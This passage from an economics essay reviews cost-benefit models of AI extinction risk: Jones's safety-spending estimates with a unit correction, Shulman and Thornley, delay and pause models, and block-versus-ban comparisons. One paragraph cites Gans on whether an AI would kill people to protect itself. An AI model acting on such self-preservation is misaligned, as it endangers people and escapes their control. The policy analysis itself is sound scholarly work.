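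Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity during a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Paying 4% of GDP to avoid a 0.3% risk implies a value of about $1.1 million per life, which is below the official value and so supports less spending. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years.

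To allow for effectiveness, Jones uses a model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In his baseline case,

- the risk of extinction is 1%, and it strikes once, after ten years;
- spending could remove at most half of that risk;
- a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- people care only about their own lives.

Jones found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk (between 0% and 2%), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and was zero in 33% of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting the interests of as many future people as are alive today raised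 the average to 18.4%, and allowing risks of up to 10% raised it to 20.7%.

### A problem with the estimates

These figures are too high because the model mixes two units of time. It measures the cost of safety spending relative to ten years of consumption but the value of life relative to one year, so the cost counts for only a tenth of what it should. In the baseline result, each person gives up 15.8% of about $56,000 in consumption a year for ten years, which costs about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

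With consistent units, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. The table shows the result for other levels of risk, with Jones's remaining assumptions unchanged.

| Extinction risk without spending | Jones's model | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would be best in more than four in five of the main simulations, instead of one in three. These figures apply to the March 2025 version of the paper, but Gilson (2026) reports the same average and proportion of simulations with no spending in an article for Stanford's business school, so the later results probably have the same problem.

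Jones's conclusion still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is high. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At those risks, optimal spending in the corrected model is between 8% and 16% of GDP a year. His conclusion also holds at lower risks if safety work is cheaper than he assumes. By his valuation of life, 1% of a year's GDP is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 12,000. In his baseline case, the first 1% lowers it by only 1 in 29,000.

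### How effective safety spending might be

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that safety spending is far more effective. They consider measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

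1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

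The benefit is about $517 billion even if we count only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost at that value.

Per dollar, these measures reduce the risk of death about twelve times as much as the first spending in Jones's baseline. But the 0.1 points is a judgement, defended by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Also, most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the most cautious assumptions used, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

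Shulman and Thornley want to show that governments should act against catastrophic risks even if future generations don't matter. They think a policy that treated the loss of those generations as an overwhelming harm would demand too much of voters. In one of their examples, such a policy would pay researchers high salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk, which amounts to a block. They therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for cheap protection, not for expensive bans.

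The economist Joshua Gans doubts that money can buy safety from superintelligent AI. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, safety spending isn't a separate option from delay, and society would have to give up growth to reduce the risk.

According to Gilson, Jones says the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps going because the others will continue whatever it does. They could all race even if everyone would be better off slowing down, so this explanation of why nobody slows down doesn't show what a household would choose. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

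Gans also argues that an AI would have no reason to kill people to protect itself as long as they valued it and didn't threaten it. This argument applies to only one of the dangers, and Gans worries more about people using AI to do harm.

Gans reports that at the conference where Jones presented his work, the economist Judy Chevalier pointed out that society's spending on asteroid defence implies a value of life of only about $750,000. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $7,500 per person, and safety spending would be much harder to justify. But governments may spend little on asteroid defence only because they neglect rare dangers, which is what Shulman and Thornley want to change.

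### Waiting to find out

Unlike a permanent block, a delay lets society decide later whether to adopt the technology. The value of waiting depends mainly on whether society could reverse a mistake.

In the tenfold gamble at γ = 3, the household would give up 68% of its consumption for a block. If society could withdraw a failed technology after one year and return to its normal path, the household would accept a block only if its consumption rose by 7% in return (with β = 0.96 and normal growth of 2%). If withdrawal took two years, the household would give up as much as 20% of its consumption for a block, because two years of near-ruin would outweigh the 90% chance of permanent riches.

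Delaying a technology can be better when a mistake would be permanent, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the model as one where uncertainty about possible disasters falls over time, which gives society a reason to delay adoption. They also cite work by Gans that reaches the opposite conclusion for harm that society can undo. If people learn about a technology's social costs only by using it, faster adoption may be justified, provided they can still withdraw it.

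Guerreiro and colleagues ask how a regulator should organise learning about a technology's risks. In their model, an AI developer can release a product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. The developer counts only the harm it suffers, and is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A tax equal to the damage would normally make the developer take account of harm to others, but it doesn't correct for the optimism, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. The regulator could set a higher tax for optimists, but it can't observe what developers believe, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

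The best policy in the model therefore has two stages. The regulator either approves the product at once or requires a test with a fixed maximum number of users. After the test, it approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products this way on small groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have since adopted the approach.

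The model assumes that withdrawing the product ends the harm. This is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but not for a system that people can copy or that could kill everyone during the test. Society would have to learn about those dangers from research and weaker systems before any release.

The research would also have to be fairly reliable. In Jones's 2024 model, with γ = 2 and a technology that raises growth to 10% without changing mortality, suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology would kill everyone. Suppose also that a safety test, available after ten years, detects some deadly technologies and never gives a false alarm. By direct calculation, the test is useful only if it detects at least 63% of deadly technologies. With a worse test, the risk remaining after a clean result would still be too high, so society would keep the ban. The highest acceptable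 risk also falls with time, from 4.9% today to 4.0% after ten years of normal growth, because a richer household has more to lose and less to gain.

### How long to wait for safety research

Delay can also help by giving researchers time to make the technology safer. Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's 2024 model by adding normal growth of 2% a year when society isn't using AI, and by letting society pause before it starts. Adding normal growth shortens the time society should use AI, from 37 years to 15 in the case where it matters most.

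Houlden then looked at a six-month pause before using AI that raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raised welfare only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people grew richer, and either society discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the other cases, postponing growth reduced welfare by more than the lower risk raised it.

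Houlden also let society choose the length of the pause, with risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, the best choice under higher risk aversion was no pause, but he corrected these results in August 2025. The program had found a choice that was better than slightly longer or shorter pauses but not the best overall. New code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed. The mistake is easy to make because a short pause can be worse than none while a long one is better than both. Houlden also warns that waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer, so a pause should come with investment in safety research.

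Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years for people who hope that AI will greatly lengthen their lives. A simple rule follows from his two life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. If safety research removes a fraction h of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about

0.024/(h + 0.025).

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes about 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait a little over nine years, until it is about 19%. If research removes half of it each year, they should wait about four years, until the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because too many would die waiting for a small improvement. Bostrom also notes that people should launch early if progress is very fast or very slow. In his model, they should launch eventually unless the risk is extremely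 high and research barely reduces it.

These delays are short because the people in his model gain so much from surviving. In Jones's 2024 model at γ = 2, if the technology brought only growth, a ten-year delay that removed all the risk would be worthwhile when the present risk was above 1.6%. If the technology also halved the death rate, the threshold would be 5.8%. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the system itself.

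### The case for going faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024) give a reason to think delay could increase the danger. As Jones describes their work, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. Faster growth would shorten this period, because richer societies value safety more relative to extra consumption.

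Suppose society faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until consumption has quadrupled, when it can afford to remove the danger. At 2% growth this takes 69 years, and the total risk is 6.7%. At 4% growth it takes half as long, so the total risk falls to 3.4% if the yearly risk stays the same. If faster growth doubles the yearly risk to 0.2%, the total is 6.7% again. Doubling the growth rate therefore lowers the total risk only if it less than doubles the yearly risk.

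This argument is strongest for dangers that last as long as society stays at a certain stage, such as an arsenal of weapons that somebody might use in any year. A permanent block that kept society at that stage would expose it to that risk every year. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from introducing the technology itself. If launching it carries a one-time risk of 10%, launching it sooner doesn't lower that risk and gives researchers less time to reduce it.

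### When a permanent block is the best choice

The next table compares the alternatives for a technology with a 10% risk of killing everyone at launch. It uses Jones's 2024 model with γ = 2, 10% growth if the technology succeeds, and no change in mortality. Each percentage, calculated directly, is the share of normal-path consumption that would leave the household as well off as the policy would.

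| Policy | Equivalent share of normal consumption |
|---|---|
| Launch now, with or without transfers | 59% |
| Permanent block costing 5%, certain to work | 95% |
| Permanent block costing 5%, with a 50% chance of working | 72% |
| Safety spending of 5% for ever, risk falls to 7% | 77% |
| Safety spending of 5% for ever, risk falls to 5% | 97% |
| Safety spending of 5% for ever, risk falls to 2% | 160% |
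| Ten-year ban costing 5% a year, then launch at 5% risk | 88% |
| Ten-year ban costing 5% a year, then launch at 2% risk | 126% |

In this case, a reliable block is better than safety spending unless the spending cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5.1% or less. It is also better than banning the technology for ten years and then launching it, unless the risk falls below 4.3% in that time. A block with only a 50% chance of working is worse than a safety programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 7%. If the technology would halve the death rate, the household would rather launch it at a 10% risk than block it.

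If a technology threatens only incomes, blocking it must also be better than transfers. With γ = 4, the household in Chen's extreme version would choose a block only if it cost less than 3.7% of consumption and the household thought the owners would probably escape the tax. The technology would also have to be hard to withdraw quickly, because otherwise a trial would be better.

A ban that is right today doesn't have to be permanent. A ban that society can lift costs no more than one it can't, and it allows a launch if research reduces the risk. A permanent ban is better only if later governments are likely enough to lift a reversible one by mistake. In the example, launching after ten years gains 6.4 units of welfare compared with keeping the ban if the risk has fallen to 2%, but loses 16 if it is still 10%. The household should therefore prefer a permanent ban if a mistaken launch is more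 than about 40% as likely as a justified one.
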